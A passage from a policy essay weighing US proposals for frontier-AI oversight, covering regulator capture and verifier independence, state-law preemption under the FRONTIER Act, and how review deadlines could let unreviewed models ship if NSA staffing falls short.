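A pilot program could settle part of the argument over legal protection for companies that report near misses. Supporters should drop the proposal if protected companies report no more near misses than unprotected ones, and opponents should accept it if protected companies report many more and victims still win the cases they deserve to win.

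### Capture, neglect and political pressure

An agency that depends on companies for its knowledge may come to see risks as they do. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises this problem about OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, under which the government's testing centre would develop some of its measurements with the firms it measured. She recommends public consultation on any change to binding rules, partly because it makes it harder for the industry to capture the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require this consultation and would also require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. The government could revoke verifiers' licences.

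But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a strict verifier might lose customers. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain stopped builders of high-rise housing from choosing who checks their work. Congress could likewise have the under secretary assign verifiers.

Funding is a simpler problem. The $10 million budget of NIST's testing centre only matches the low estimate of what the voluntary hub would cost to run. A new office with the same budget could be given responsibility for these warnings, but it would have too few experts.

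Political pressure is harder to guard against. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary and issue the emergency orders. A Secretary who issued an order against a company out of dislike would have to give written reasons and defend the order at a hearing and in court. The bill's summary lists no comparable remedy if a Secretary ignores a real danger to please the industry. A verifier's referral would at least leave a record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and such an agency could also examine what officials did with the warning.

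People who fear capture should be reassured if the office regularly imposed unwelcome changes on the largest developers and if outside reviewers found that it had missed little. If it never disagreed with those developers over several years of incidents, its defenders would need to explain that record by something other than chance.

### Should the states keep their own laws?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an advocacy group, objected to similar rules in the June draft because states had been a "backstop" when Congress stalled, according to Roll Call (2026). State officials may also notice local harm that federal officials would miss.

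Supporters of one national system reply that a frontier model is the same in every state, and that filling out several reporting forms wastes time in an emergency. Overlap helps more with noticing a danger than with responding to it, so Congress could let states receive reports and set stricter reporting rules while leaving emergency orders to one federal office. The proposal in Trahan's November summary is a step in this direction, since it would override only weaker state laws.

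Khan warned of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before their federal replacement works. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to set up a channel for reports. If the state duties ended on the day the Act became law, developers could go up to six months without being required to send a warning to anyone.

Comparing the lists of reports could show who is right. The case for keeping the state systems would be strong if California and New York learned of serious incidents that federal officials had missed, but the case for one system would improve if the states received only copies of the reports federal officials already had.

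### The cost of waiting for a review

Mandatory reviews could delay models that help doctors, programmers or the people who defend computer networks. The American AI Security Act limits this delay by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. The strength of the review then depends on whether the NSA has enough staff to finish on time.

Suppose one team takes 20 days to review a model and developers submit a new one every 15 days. Each model would wait five days longer than the one before it. The team would finish reviewing the ninth model 60 days after its submission, just in time, but the tenth would reach the deadline before its review was finished. Developers could start releasing unreviewed models less than seven months after the system began, even if everyone at the NSA worked well.

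Without the deadline, models would wait in a queue, as high-rise projects have in England. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal would also let developers proceed after a missed deadline, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A compromise would let low-risk models through automatically but hold any model in which reviewers had already found a serious danger.

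Critics and supporters of mandatory review should both judge it by how often the NSA finds a serious problem that the developer missed. If it found none in 50 reviews, despite having the staff and access to do the work properly, the delays would be hard to justify.
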